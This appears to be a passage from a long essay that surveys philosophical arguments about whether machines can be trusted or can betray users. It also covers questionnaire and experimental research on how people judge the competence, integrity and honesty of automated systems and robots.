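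### Goodwill and the intentional stance

Ryan argues that a machine can't have goodwill because goodwill requires caring, and caring requires feeling something. Programmers can make a system produce the right response, but the result doesn't matter to the system.

Ryan says that a computer that won't start, an elevator that is out of order and a dog that tears up a couch while its owner is at work can only disappoint us. That seems right for the elevator. But the dog has feelings and may well be fond of its owner, so on a goodwill account it seems plausible to trust it. If it still can't betray anyone, the reason must be that it isn't morally responsible for the couch. The dog example therefore supports Ryan's premise about responsibility, but it counts against using feelings to decide what can betray us.

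Another reply sets a lower standard for having a will. Daniel Dennett observed that people often predict a thing best by treating it as rational. Someone playing against a chess program could in principle predict its next move from the code, but does far better to ask what a player who wanted to win would do in that position. Dennett called this strategy the intentional stance: one works out what the thing ought to believe given its situation and want given its purpose, then predicts that it will act accordingly. For Dennett, a system really has beliefs and desires if this strategy predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail.

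Starke and colleagues defend trust in medical AI. They hold, in Zanotti and colleagues' summary, that something must have intentions of a kind to be trustworthy, but they weaken the notion of intention enough for a machine to qualify. For example, a doctor might reasonably say that a diagnostic system is trying not to miss tumours, and use that to predict that it will flag doubtful scans.

The intentional stance also applies to the sponsored navigation app. "It wants me to pass the shop" predicts the app's routes better than "it wants me to get to work", so on Dennett's view the app may really have a goal that conflicts with the driver's. The same could be true of a robot that hides an ability from its user, one of the types of robot deception John Danaher distinguishes.

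A conflict of goals isn't enough for betrayal. A fox's goals conflict with those of the hens, but the fox doesn't wrong them. Starke and colleagues have a fair answer to people who say that machines have no intentions, but most philosophers think betrayal involves more than an intention to act against someone. Dennett himself saw AI systems as tools.

### Commitments and blame

The philosopher Herman Tavani imagines riding in a driverless car with a robot chauffeur called Johnny-Bot. His wife needs to get to hospital, so he tells it to drive through a red light. It refuses, because its job is to protect the passengers, and it resists when he tries to take the controls. Tavani says he would feel let down, but that it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betraying him, because its software left it no freedom to act otherwise. Ryan agrees and adds that only full moral agents can betray.

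The case would be more persuasive if a human chauffeur in the same situation had clearly betrayed his passenger, but he might not have. A chauffeur who refuses to run a red light because he fears a crash is keeping one of his commitments, and the passenger may be furious without having been betrayed. A fairer test would give the robot a worse reason, such as a payment from a hospital on the far side of town. Many people would call a human chauffeur who took that money a traitor. They might hesitate to call the robot one, and we could then learn something about machines from their hesitation, since the two cases would otherwise be the same.

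Hawley's account offers another way to argue that machines can betray, because it allows commitments to come with a role. Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, describes a "contractual" approach that builds on her work. On this approach, an AI system deserves trust if and only if it works as it is supposed to in the setting where people use it. A navigation app that is supposed to find the fastest route but chooses a sponsored one would therefore break its contract.

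Ryan responds by asking who made the contract. When someone buys a lamp on eBay, he says, she relies on the website but trusts the company. If she is cheated through the website, the company has broken its commitment, however clever the software is. Some philosophers worry that holding developers responsible is unfair, because they can't fully control a system that learns. Ryan finds it absurd that a carmaker could deny responsibility for a fatal fault because the car made its own decisions.

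Ryan seems right about the carmaker, but more than one party can be to blame. When a bank clerk steals from a customer, the clerk and the bank may both have wronged her. So the carmaker's responsibility doesn't prove that the machine has none. For that, Ryan needs his claim that a machine can't understand what somebody has entrusted to it or judge whether it should do it. The claim is plausible for a route planner, but it is the part of his argument most vulnerable to changes in technology. Zanotti and colleagues set aside the possibility of fully ethical machines as conjecture, without calling it incoherent.

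### What trust is for

In *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Pepijn Al reaches a similar conclusion by asking what trust does for us. Al starts from Jones's idea that trust helps people manage their dependence on others. Someone who trusts a friend with a secret is partly telling her "I'm counting on you", which gives a trustworthy friend an extra reason to keep it. Trust therefore makes the person who trusts a little safer.

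Trusting a machine does not make it behave better. A car is just as likely to break down if its owner expects it to keep going, and YouTube's algorithm won't recommend better videos to people who trust it. Since trust can't serve its purpose of influencing the trusted party here, Al concludes that people rely on these systems rather than trust them, and that they should direct their trust at developers, who can respond to it.

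Al doesn't restrict trust to humans. He thinks we can trust a hospital if the people in it respond to our trust, and that we can trust a dog if it does the same. Like Al, Ryan denies that we can trust AI, but they disagree about dogs because Ryan's test is whether the trusted party is responsible.

Al's claim about machines depends on what counts as responding. If a change in behaviour is enough, the claim is empirical and may be false for some machines. A chatbot's answer depends on the words it receives, so telling it "I'm counting on you" could well change the answer, and perhaps improve it. If the machine must change because it cares about being counted on, the argument needs Ryan's premise about goodwill after all. Al's examples, cars and video recommendations, fit the claim either way because they don't respond in either sense.

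Al also argues that blaming Google Maps for a wrong turn makes no sense, because the system can't do what we demand of it when we blame it, and blame won't change how it plans the next route. The point about ability is stronger, because blame can be fitting even when it has no effect. A widow who discovers from old letters that her husband lied to her for years can't change his behaviour by resenting him, but nobody would call her resentment a mistake.

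### Objects that betray

In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, C. Thi Nguyen accepts that people often trust agents in the ways Baier and Jones describe, but argues that an unquestioning attitude, like Boyd's towards his alarm clock, is another kind of trust. A climber who trusts her rope puts its reliability out of her mind. Someone who trusts an online calendar just goes to the events it shows. People who trust in this way not only have no doubts at the moment but are also disposed to brush aside any that come up.

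A 2021 New Statesman essay presenting this view explains why people would want such an attitude. A husband who buys whatever his wife puts on the shopping list treats her thinking about groceries as equal to his own. Someone who writes down her conclusions in Google Docs and later acts on them treats the program as equal to her memory. Both save much effort by letting something outside themselves directly guide their actions. They are also vulnerable if it fails, and the host of a Prindle Institute interview with Nguyen warned that this reliance leaves people at the mercy of powerful corporations.

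In the New Statesman essay, Nguyen writes that "it's not just other people that can betray me", and gives the example of hands that stop doing what their owner wants. If a tool has become part of how someone acts, as a bow has for a violinist, its failure may feel more like the failure of a hand than like bad weather.

*Hinge trust* (Coliva, 2025) draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's *On Certainty* to describe a basic trust in people, objects and our own senses that comes before we can form any justified beliefs. If Coliva is right, philosophers are mistaken to start with reliance and ask what must be added to make it trust.

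Nguyen's view describes familiar experiences very well, but his betrayals don't involve the kind of wrong that the driver complains of. Someone whose hand trembles may feel horror or grief, but the hand hasn't wronged her. She has no complaint against it and can't reasonably ask it to apologise. If betrayal is a breach that wrongs someone, her hand has failed her without betraying her. Nguyen can argue that this definition is too narrow, while his opponents can argue that he is using the word in a new sense. The Königsberg case is also awkward for him, because he seems committed to saying that the neighbours trusted Kant as soon as they stopped wondering whether he would turn up.

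His most useful suggestion for people who study users is that the strength of someone's reaction may depend on how large a part the system played in her life. A driver who has followed her navigation app unquestioningly for two years might be more upset by an innocent map error than an occasional user would be by a sponsored route. An experimenter who measured only how upset they were could easily conclude that the first driver suspected deception.

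### Whether anger at a machine fits

Safdari (2024), in *Toward an empathy-based trust in human-otheroid relations*, sets out a common argument that we don't trust machines. It holds that we have a distinctive experience of betrayal when somebody breaches our trust, and that we don't have this experience when a machine fails us.

The second step is doubtful as a claim about what people feel. Boyd thought he might well feel betrayed by an alarm clock that stayed silent. Al admits that we might want to blame Google Maps. Stamatiou and Karakonstantis believe that people often take the participant stance towards voice assistants. They also mention an American couple who sued Google after its maps led them into a dangerous neighbourhood, where attackers injured and robbed them. Some of this evidence is weak, because shouting at a frozen laptop may only express frustration, and people who sue Google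 are complaining about a company. But the claim that nobody feels betrayed by a machine is false if even one user sincerely does.

Ryan first says that people don't typically associate feelings of betrayal with dogs, elevators or computers, and then that people can only "justly" feel disappointed by them. A survey could refute the first claim, but the second is about what people are entitled to feel. It could therefore be true however many users feel angry, provided Ryan can show that their anger is misplaced.

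The argument from fitting emotions restates a view about who can be responsible, so it isn't independent evidence about machines. We can show someone that her fear of a televised tiger is misplaced by pointing at the screen, but to show her that feeling betrayed by an app is misplaced, we have to point to something the app lacks, such as responsibility for its choices. Ryan's argument already relies on the premise that apps lack this responsibility. If she accepts the premise, she already has reason to think the app can't betray her, without any appeal to feelings, and if she rejects it, hearing that her feelings don't fit won't persuade her.

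Even between people, how betrayed someone feels is a poor measure of how badly they were wronged. Ryan says he might feel less betrayed and more disappointed if his partner were unfaithful a second time, because he would have less confidence in her by then. He may be right about the feeling, but the second affair would hardly be a smaller wrong than the first.

A feeling of betrayal can still show how a person sees the machine, which we couldn't learn from a definition of trust. Suppose the driver is furious about the slow street, then learns that the map was just out of date. If her anger disappears, she had probably seen the delay as something done to her on purpose. If it remains, she may be angry at the company's carelessness, or she may be upset at losing a tool she had taken for granted.

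Safdari thinks that trust in machines grows out of empathy and past dealings with them, through which people come to see machines as "otheroids", or pseudo-others with minds of a sort. This may be why many people feel betrayed by machines. Whether they are right to feel betrayed depends on what the machine is, however long they have dealt with it.

### Choosing a concept of trust

The philosopher Viehoff suggests that there may be no fact that settles the disagreement. Viehoff proposes treating trust the way astronomers treated "planet" in 2006, when they adopted a definition that excluded Pluto. They chose the definition because it worked best with their theories of how planets form, not because they had discovered that Pluto was a different kind of object. This approach, called conceptual engineering, asks what concept it would be best for people to have.

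A good concept of trust should distinguish trust from mere reliance, help to explain why people cooperate, explain the emotions that follow a breach, and account for distrust. Viehoff compares concepts that cover only agents with wider ones like Nguyen's and finds neither kind clearly better. Either kind meets these aims well enough if everybody shares the concept and knows what it means.

In practice, people may say they trust an AI, meaning only that they have stopped checking it, and still slip into assuming that it means well or will answer for its mistakes. Ryan worries about this confusion and thinks it helps companies escape responsibility. Viehoff replies that people could clear it up either by learning the wider concept of trust properly or by giving up the word.

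Viehoff also sees a drawback in giving up the idea that AI can be trusted. If AI is the wrong kind of thing to trust, then distrusting it makes no sense either. On this view, Zanotti and colleagues argue, calling an AI untrustworthy is as much a mistake as ascribing a colour to a number. A company could tell a driver who says "I distrust this app" that she is talking nonsense, and all she could properly do is stop using it. Viehoff thinks this is a serious loss when large companies deploy systems that their users don't understand and can't easily avoid. Open distrust of a product can also push its designers to improve it.

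Ryan and Al can reply that she should distrust the company. That is often better advice, because the company can respond. But she may not know whether the app's maker, the supplier of its maps or an advertiser is behind the odd routes, and then "I distrust this app" is the most accurate thing she can say. So Viehoff has a decent case for keeping the word, but not for saying that the app can betray her. He doesn't claim that it can, since he distinguishes whether a hostile emotion is useful from whether it fits. He also admits that it is hard to predict how the choice of words would affect people.

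### Trust as the absence of checking

Ferrario's account, published in December 2025, largely sets betrayal aside. He starts from what people want when they rely on AI: output that serves their purpose, no wasted effort, and well-calibrated reliance. He then treats trust as a quantity that every case of reliance has. It is greater when the person devotes fewer resources to monitoring the system, and also when she is more confident that it will succeed and expects to gain more from it.

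His example is Bob, a lung specialist who uses an AI system to look for COVID-19 in X-rays. Bob follows its correct predictions and overrules its wrong ones. His colleagues get equally good results, but Bob trusts the system less. He says "you can never be too sure," so he reads its documentation, interrupts other doctors for second opinions and has an engineer build him a special interface.

This helps research because a hospital can record how often Bob checks a scan without first deciding whether the software has a will. Ferrario also considers that a hospital may require checks Bob thinks unnecessary. In that case, Bob's trust can still grow because his confidence does, but a record of his checking would no longer show it. Ferrario acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the quantitative model systematically.

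Ferrario's framework measures how much Bob checks the system, but not what he is checking for. Bob might worry that the system is inaccurate, or that its maker has tuned it to recommend an expensive drug that the maker also sells. Either worry could lead him to spend twenty minutes a day checking, but he would concentrate on blurred scans if he feared inaccuracy and on cases where the expensive drug was an option if he feared the maker. If Ferrario also recorded where Bob checks, his framework would be useful to both sides of the dispute about intent.

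### What the arguments leave to evidence

This kind of analysis can show what follows from a position. For example, anyone who argues that machines can't betray because they have no feelings needs a different reason to exclude dogs, which do have feelings. Analysis can also narrow a dispute. Ryan, Al and Nguyen could all accept that the company behind the sponsored route may have betrayed the driver, so they disagree only about whether the app did.

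Whether a route-planning app can betray someone depends on the definition of betrayal. If betrayal means a wrong done by someone responsible for it, the app almost certainly can't betray anyone. If it means the failure of something a person had stopped questioning, the app can betray someone, and so can a rope. The first definition is closer to what people usually mean when they accuse somebody of betrayal, and it distinguishes being wronged from having bad luck. That is a good reason to prefer it, though someone who wants the word for another purpose needn't accept it.

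A definition can't establish which of these attitudes a particular user has. Zanotti and colleagues caution that trust in real life is psychologically complex and may vary between cultures, and that philosophical analysis might not capture all of it. But researchers could test what the philosophers' theories suggest by comparing drivers who check every route with drivers who stopped checking long ago. They could tell half of each group that a delay came from an old map and the other half that it came from a sponsor, keeping the likelihood of further delays the same. If Nguyen has described the attitude that matters most, the drivers who had stopped checking should react more strongly whatever the cause. If Holton's or Hawley's account is closer to the truth about these drivers, the sponsor's involvement should make more difference than whether they had stopped checking.

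## What questionnaires show about intent and honesty in machines

An experimenter who told some drivers about an old map and others about a sponsor would still need to measure how each group saw the app. Most researchers do this with a questionnaire, which asks people how well each statement or adjective on a list describes the machine, and then average the answers. The results depend heavily on who chose the words, and on what people do when a word makes no sense to them as a description of a machine. Even a list that includes words such as "deceptive" and "sincere" is therefore a less direct measure of whether people see intent and honesty in machines than it appears to be.

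### Why a machine scale mentions deception

The most widely used questionnaire on trust in automation has 12 statements, which people rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). The first is "The system is deceptive". The second is about underhanded behaviour, and the third is about suspicion of the system's intent, action or outputs. Statements that an engineer would expect, such as "The system is reliable", come later.

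Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the scale in 2000. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) had already described how they made it in a longer report, *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*. They wanted to start from data, and complained that earlier researchers had taken their questions from theory and had assumed, without evidence, that trust in machines resembles trust in people.

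The researchers collected 138 words from dictionaries, thesauri and earlier questionnaires. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English marked each word as positively related, negatively related or unrelated to trust. The students also described trust and distrust in their own words, which added 38 more. The researchers then dropped words that most students thought irrelevant or that the students disagreed about, and kept 96, though the counts in their report don't quite add up. These included "reliability" and "competence", but also "betray", "cheat", "lie" and "love".

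Next, 120 people at the university rated how closely each word was related to trust or to distrust. Some thought about trust between people, some about trust in automated systems, and some about trust in general. For automated systems, the trust and distrust ratings correlated at −0.95, so Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one dimension. Finally, participants judged how similar pairs of words were. The researchers used these judgments to sort the words into 12 groups and wrote a statement for each group.

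Deception is therefore in the scale because English speakers connect the word with distrust, even when they have automated systems in mind. None of the participants had to judge an actual machine, and someone can know that cheating destroys trust without believing that a machine has ever cheated her. Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database say that Jian and colleagues tested single words but published whole statements, which they may never have tested. The reviewers also say that the word groups behind the machine scale seem to match those for trust between people.

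### Whether suspicion forms a separate factor

If people judge a machine's honesty separately from its performance, their answers about honesty should correlate more with each other than with their answers about reliability. Factor analysis looks for such groups. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) applied it to the Jian scale and found two groups, as two earlier analyses had. One contained the statements about deception, underhandedness, suspicion and harmful outcomes, and the other contained the seven favourable statements. The remaining statement, about being wary of the system, belonged partly to each.

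This split probably separates unfavourable statements from favourable ones, rather than moral judgements from judgements of performance. "The system has integrity" was in the same group as "The system is reliable". If people were keeping honesty apart from performance, integrity should have been grouped with deception, as its opposite. People often answer negatively worded questions alike, whatever the questions are about.

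Researchers usually report a single average for the whole scale, which hides the distinction between performance and integrity. McGrath and colleagues gave 270 people short stories about a self-driving car, a virtual assistant or a medical app that performed well or badly. Another 270 read about systems with high or low integrity, meaning roughly whether the system operates fairly and serves its user's goals. Poor performance lowered the average by 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations, and poor integrity by 1.5 to 2.5. Both effects are large, so a low average alone doesn't show whether someone thinks a system is inaccurate or dishonest.

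McGrath and colleagues also asked how readily participants trust other people. In the performance study, the answers were not significantly related to trust in any of the three systems. In the integrity study, they were significantly related to trust in the assistant and, among people who had read the high-integrity version, to trust in a flight-booking app. This modestly supports the intent-based account. People may draw on their general view of others when a machine's fairness is in question, but not when only its accuracy is. However, the relationship did not appear for the self-driving car, and the two studies had different participants.

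The scale may also bias answers. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues examined this possibility in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’*, because researchers so often use the scale unaltered. They found that the original version is skewed towards positive ratings, even though it opens with all five unfavourable statements, which might be expected to make people more critical. The order of the statements may explain the skew, though the skew alone doesn't identify its cause. Someone who has just denied that a system is deceptive, underhanded and harmful may feel committed to praising it.

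### A measure with separate moral words

Malle and Ullman tried to separate the kinds of trust that the Jian scale mixes. They first asked people to place 62 words and phrases about trustworthiness on a range from trust that an agent can complete a task to trust that it won't put you at risk. They expected two groups of words but found four, which they named reliable, capable, ethical and sincere.

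In a second study, the researchers cut the list to 32 words, added five irrelevant ones, and asked people to sort them all into five bins. Four bins represented types of person, one for each quality, and the fifth was for words that didn't belong. Between 51 and 88 per cent of participants agreed on where the leading words in each bin should go. The first full version of the questionnaire, the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, kept 16 words, four for each quality.

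Ullman and Malle (2019) explain in *MDMT* how to use the questionnaire. People rate each word from 0 ("not at all") to 7 ("very") or tick "Does Not Fit", which the researcher treats as a missing answer. The score for each quality is the average of the remaining ratings. The average for the reliable and capable words is the score for performance trust (which they call capacity trust), and the average for the ethical and sincere words is the score for moral trust.

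Suppose Marta fills in the form after learning that a shop has paid for her navigation app's route.

| Quality | Marta's ratings | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | reliable 5, predictable 6, someone you can count on 3, consistent 6 | 5.0 |
| Capable | capable 7, skilled 6, competent 6, meticulous "Does Not Fit" | 6.3 |
| Ethical | ethical 2, respectable 3, principled "Does Not Fit", has integrity "Does Not Fit" | 2.5 |
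| Sincere | candid 1, sincere "Does Not Fit", genuine "Does Not Fit", authentic "Does Not Fit" | 1.0 |
| **Performance trust** | seven ratings that add up to 39 | **5.6** |
| **Moral trust** | three ratings that add up to 6 | **2.0** |

The Jian scale would have averaged Marta's good opinion of the app's skill with her bad opinion of its conduct, while this form scores them separately. But her moral trust score depends on only three of the eight moral words. A neighbour who rated all eight at 2 would also score 2.0, although he thinks the app has a bad character and she mostly thinks it has none. A researcher who wants to know whether people see intent in machines should therefore report the ticks along with the averages.

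Without the "Does Not Fit" option, Marta would have had to rate all eight moral words, and her moral trust score could have changed even though her opinion had not. If she gave a 4 to each of the five words she had marked "Does Not Fit", because 4 is near the middle of the scale, her score would rise to 3.25. If she gave each of them a 0, because an app has no sincerity, her score would fall to 0.75.

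### The test with 32 conditions

Ullman and Malle, in *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust*, recruited 798 people online and analysed answers from 759. Each participant read about a robot working in an airport, a bar, a nuclear reactor facility or an airplane, and rated it on all 16 words. They then read that the robot had become better or worse in one of the four qualities, and rated it again. The four settings, four qualities and two directions of change made 32 conditions, each with about 25 people.

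In the airport story, a robot security officer picks out suspicious travellers for pat-downs. To change its reliability, Ullman and Malle had it complete the task 10 or 4 times out of 10, instead of 7. To change its ethics, they had it follow all the airport's procedures, or disregard them, instead of following most.

Ratings of the eight reliable and capable words rose and fell together, and so did ratings of the eight ethical and sincere words. A statistical analysis of the changes found just these two groups, one for performance and one for morality. This is better evidence of a moral factor than anything from the Jian scale, because all 16 words are favourable, so a difference between positive and negative wording can't explain the split.

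The two kinds of trust were far from independent, though. News about one quality also changed ratings of the others, and Ullman and Malle call the similarity between the two dimensions "notable". Changes in the story also affected ratings on the performance words much more than ratings on the moral words.

The sincerity condition was the closest this study came to testing deception. In it, the robot still picked out travellers but did not tell them the real reason. This hardly affected any of the ratings, explaining at most 3 per cent of the variation. People may not care whether a robot is sincere, or they may think that a security officer, human or robot, has good reason not to tell suspects why it stopped them. The same sentence about a navigation app might have produced a very different result.

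### From four qualities to five

The first version had no words for benevolence, one of the main reasons people trust each other. For his dissertation, Ullman therefore asked 92 people to sort 41 terms, including "kind" and "looks out for others", into two to six unlabelled bins. About three-quarters used four or more. When participants named their bins afterwards, the most common names were "moral", "competent", "honest", "dependable" and "caring".

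The revised questionnaire has 20 words for five qualities. It adds benevolence to the moral half, and *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024) lists the words for it as "benevolent", "kind", "considerate" and "has goodwill". The sincere group is now called "transparent" and includes that word. This label is ambiguous for machines because it can mean being open about motives, but engineers also call software transparent when users can see how it works. Users could rate an app highly on "transparent" because it displays the formula behind every route, without thinking it candid.

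Malle and Ullman report that scores for the five qualities usually correlate above 0.5 and that analyses still tend to find only two factors. They suggest that people may distinguish more kinds of trust in concept than they do when judging a particular robot. The sorting studies fit this, because sorting words doesn't involve assessing a machine. Ullman also found that information about an agent's kindness changed benevolence scores more than the others, so the finer distinctions do sometimes appear in scores. The evidence for these distinctions is hard to check from the published papers. Reviewers for the HRI Scale Database rated the revised version at 23 per cent, against 62 for the original, and noted that much of the information on its development is in the dissertation.

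### Words that people say do not apply to robots

In *Can You Trust Your Trust Measure?*, Chita-Tegmark, Law and colleagues (2021) studied cases where people declined to rate a robot on a word. They used an earlier word list by Ullman and Malle and two other questionnaires, one about willingness to rely on a robot and one about how often it does things such as malfunction. Participants could rate each item or answer that it did not apply, either to this robot or to robots in general.

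In the first study, 78 people read about a robot that leads them to the wrong room and spins in circles. Later, as smoke fills the office, it beckons them away from an exit sign. Each person then completed either one of two questionnaires or one half of Ullman and Malle's list. Those given the moral half said on average that 34.3 per cent of its words did not apply to robots in general. Almost half of them said this of "principled", and more than 40 per cent said it of "truthful" and "benevolent". The average for the performance half was 6.7 per cent, and nobody said this of any item in the other two questionnaires.

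All 126 participants in the second study completed all the questionnaires. Some read the evacuation story again. Others read about a computer game against a humanoid robot, which promises not to immobilise their spaceship, immobilises it anyway, and apologises, claiming that it pushed the wrong button. About half of each group had the option to say that an item did not apply.

| Average share of words that people called not applicable | Evacuation, first study | Evacuation, second study | Game, second study |
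|---|---|---|---|
| Moral words, to robots in general | 34.3% | 19.4% | 4.0% |
| Moral words, to this robot | 5.7% | 12.5% | 1.7% |
| Performance words, to robots in general | 6.7% | 4.7% | 1.3% |
| Performance words, to this robot | 9.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% |

A story about one robot affected people's answers about robots in general. The share of moral words they ruled out for all robots was about a fifth as large after the game story as after the evacuation story. Chita-Tegmark and colleagues conclude that people's mental models of robots are fragile, and advise against deleting moral words just because they seem absurd for one machine.

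This is some evidence against the view that people simply reject moral words for machines. But the second robot, unlike the first, looks human, talks, makes a promise and breaks it, and any of these differences could have caused the drop. A supporter of the performance-based account can also argue that "truthful" is easier to rate once a robot has said something. Participants could compare its promise with what it did, as they might compare a weather forecast with the weather, without supposing that it meant to mislead them.

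Chita-Tegmark and colleagues also asked people in the first study to explain their answers, and some explanations undermine the usual reading of the scores. One participant strongly agreed that the robot was genuine because they couldn't see how it could be disingenuous. People who said robots can't lie or have ill intent gave high ratings, while people who said robots have no feelings gave low ones. Others based their answers on the programmer, or on the fact that the robot had gone to the wrong room. So a high score for honesty may come from someone who thinks the robot has good intentions or from someone who thinks it has no intentions at all, and only the first person is likely to feel betrayed later.

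The overall scores were similar whether or not people could opt out. In the evacuation story, the average on the moral words was 4.03 out of 7 both with and without the option. In the game story it was 3.20 with the option and 3.43 without, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is reassuring for anyone who only wants to compare averages, but with only 30 to 35 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

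Averages on this scale are hard to interpret, because 4 stands for "neither disagree nor agree" and people chose it more often for the words that others had called not applicable. An average of 4.03 therefore looks like moderate moral trust but may partly reflect people's refusal to answer the question. Chita-Tegmark and colleagues recommend a scale running from "dishonest" to "honest", with separate boxes for "not enough information" and for the two kinds of "not applicable".

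### Definitions and measures that drift apart

Researchers can set out to study one kind of trust and measure another. In *Trust*, Law and Scheutz (2019) reviewed 33 experiments on human-robot interaction published in 2018 and 2019. They distinguished performance-based trust from relation-based trust, their rough equivalent of moral trust, and found that researchers often conflated the two. Many were interested in relation-based trust but lacked objective ways to measure it.

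For example, the researchers You and Robert varied whether a robot shared the participant's gender and attitude to work. These similarities concern the relationship between person and robot, but the researchers measured their effect with the Jian scale, whose single average could rise because people found the robot either more loyal or more competent. Herse and colleagues varied whether a robot considered people's preferences before recommending a restaurant, and counted how many followed its advice, which at least records behaviour. But people may follow advice that suits their tastes because they expect a better dinner, without having any view about whether the robot cares.

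Researchers don't agree about which words belong to which kind of trust. Law and Scheutz list transparency under performance-based trust, whereas Malle and Ullman's revision lists it under moral trust. If a robot started to explain its decisions, one team could report a gain in performance trust and another a gain in moral trust, even though the participants reacted the same way.

Everett and colleagues compare 12 questionnaires on trust in AI and find that half include both performance and moral items. One of the other six has a subscale called "purpose", which illustrates the ambiguity in Lee and See's term. The subscale includes the statement that the system is "programmed specifically to complete this task". Everett and colleagues point out that designers can build a system for a specific purpose and still have unethical intentions.

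This drift makes it hard to combine results across studies. Everett and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which performance predicted trust in all five categories of AI, but more strongly for algorithms and automated vehicles than for social robots and chatbots. That would make sense if people judge chatbots partly on their apparent character. But studies of chatbots may also be more likely to use questionnaires with moral words, which would explain part of the difference.

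### Whether the form suggests the answer

A driver may never have thought about whether her navigation app is honest. When she reads the word "sincere" on a form, she tries to work out what it would mean for an app, remembers the advertisements on the map, and gives the app a 2. The rating fairly reports what she now thinks, but she got the idea of judging the app's sincerity from the form. Chita-Tegmark and colleagues warn of this danger, saying that researchers should detect people's social trust in robots without suggesting it.

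The "Does Not Fit" option only partly solves the problem. The driver can decline to answer, but she has already read a question that implies an app might be sincere. The risk of suggestion is greater when people fill in the form twice. In the 2019 test, participants rated the robot on eight moral words before they read about the change in its behaviour. Some may have seen its rule-breaking as a moral matter only because they had already been asked to rate its integrity.

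Landes, Claessens and Everett tested in a preprint which statements about trust make sense to ordinary speakers. People accepted "I trust the AI" but rejected "I trust the moon" and "I trust the number five". The researchers take this to suggest that people think AI can have good intentions, like other social agents. The results count against the claim that ordinary speakers find talk of trusting AI meaningless. They are weaker evidence about intentions, because nobody depends on the number five to do a job, and people can say they trust their brakes without thinking them kind. The case that people attribute intentions to AI would be stronger if they found "The AI has my interests at heart" much more natural than the same sentence about brakes.

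But suggestion can't easily explain every result. In the second study by Chita-Tegmark and colleagues, people read the same words after both stories but rejected far more of them after the evacuation story. The words alone can't have caused that difference, although they may have a stronger effect on someone who has just read about a talking robot. Suggestion is therefore mainly a problem for claims about how many people see honesty or malice in a machine, and less of a problem for comparisons between machines or between kinds of failure.

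A form without the moral words isn't neutral either. On Muir and Moray's form, an operator who suspected the pump's manufacturer of cheating had nowhere to say so. Researchers could avoid both problems by asking people to describe the machine in their own words before showing them a list. They could also give half the participants the list before an important choice and the other half after it, to see whether reading the moral words changes what people do.

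Most of these results also come from people who had read a few sentences about a machine. *Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024) cautions that a measure tested this way may not work reliably in real interactions. *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023), a laboratory study, offers encouraging evidence. Moral trust fell significantly after a physically present robot violated people's trust, while the change in performance trust was not significant. But technical problems with the robot left usable data from only 14 people.

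The intent-based account also predicts that moral ratings will forecast behaviour that reliability ratings don't, but none of these studies tested this. McGrath and colleagues came closest. In their performance study, a statistical model that included scores on the Jian scale explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in people's stated intentions to use a system. But the model used the overall average score, so the result doesn't show whether the statements about deception contributed anything. They also made a three-item version of the scale, which Everett and colleagues classify as not mixing moral and performance items, and it predicted intentions in much the same way as the full scale. That favours the performance-based account a little, but intending to follow an imaginary app has no consequences, and people might choose differently if a dishonest machine could take their money.

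## Experiments with machines that err, choose or lie

Suppose three drivers each arrive ten minutes late because of a navigation app. The first app has an old map. The second has an accurate map but keeps some cars off the bypass so that traffic flows better for everyone else. The third reports that the bypass is closed, although its data show that it is open. Since the delay is the same, any difference in how the drivers react must be due to the reason for it.

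An experimenter can compare an error, a choice and a lie in this way, then repeat the three cases with a human navigator reading out the directions. Comparing the app's error with its choice tests whether people care about a machine's reasons at all. A choice needn't be dishonest, so comparing it with the lie shows whether people mind the intent or the dishonesty. Comparing the app with the human navigator shows whether people care less about a machine's reasons than about a person's.

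If the drivers expect the same number of future delays from each app, only the intent-based account predicts that the second and third apps will lose more trust than the first.

### One explosion, two explanations

In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (2025), Kox, Hennekens and colleagues sent 44 students, most of them Dutch, on two missions in a computer game that resembled a first-person shooter. Each student scouted for enemy troops while following a partner that could detect explosives. The partner was a human soldier for half the students and a four-legged robot for the other half, though a researcher in the next room steered both.

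Early in each mission, the partner reported that it and the student had avoided an explosive. After its next instruction, an explosion a few metres ahead startled the student but did no harm. On one mission, the partner then admitted that its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive. On the other, it said it had advised the quickest route because they were losing time. Both times, it acknowledged that the student had been in danger.

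The students rated their partner's ability, benevolence and integrity from 1 to 5 at three points. The second rating came after the explosion but before the explanation, so the first two ratings should be similar in both missions, and they are.

| Average rating | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability, error | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Ability, choice | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
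| Benevolence, error | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Benevolence, choice | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Integrity, error | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Integrity, choice | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

The explosion mostly lowered ratings of ability. Hearing about the weak sensor then raised all three ratings and returned benevolence to its starting level. Hearing about the choice raised ability, left integrity about the same, and lowered benevolence by another half point. The overall pattern was statistically significant, with a conventionally large effect size (η² = 0.17).

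This supports the intent-based account, and the choice was mild. The students had orders to search the area quickly as well as thoroughly, so the partner was pursuing a goal they shared. Kox and colleagues wanted a case like this because they thought earlier experiments relied too much on robots that were selfish for no obvious reason.

The students had at least as much reason to expect more danger after the error as after the choice. A partner who puts speed first today will probably do so tomorrow, but a weak sensor will also miss the next explosive, and nobody promised to replace it. This counts against reading the benevolence ratings as forecasts, though a supporter of the performance-based account could point to one of the statements students rated, "I believe that my partner would act in my best interest".

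The wording of the explanations is a bigger problem. The partner who made an error began by saying "I failed to advise you correctly", while the partner who made a choice admitted no failure. Kox and colleagues suggest that this admission may have worked as an apology. If so, they compared an apology for an error with a defence of a choice, and the apology may explain some of the difference. Some students also blamed the sensor rather than the partner, even when the partner was a robot and the sensor was part of it. That could explain why admitting a weakness raised ratings of ability.

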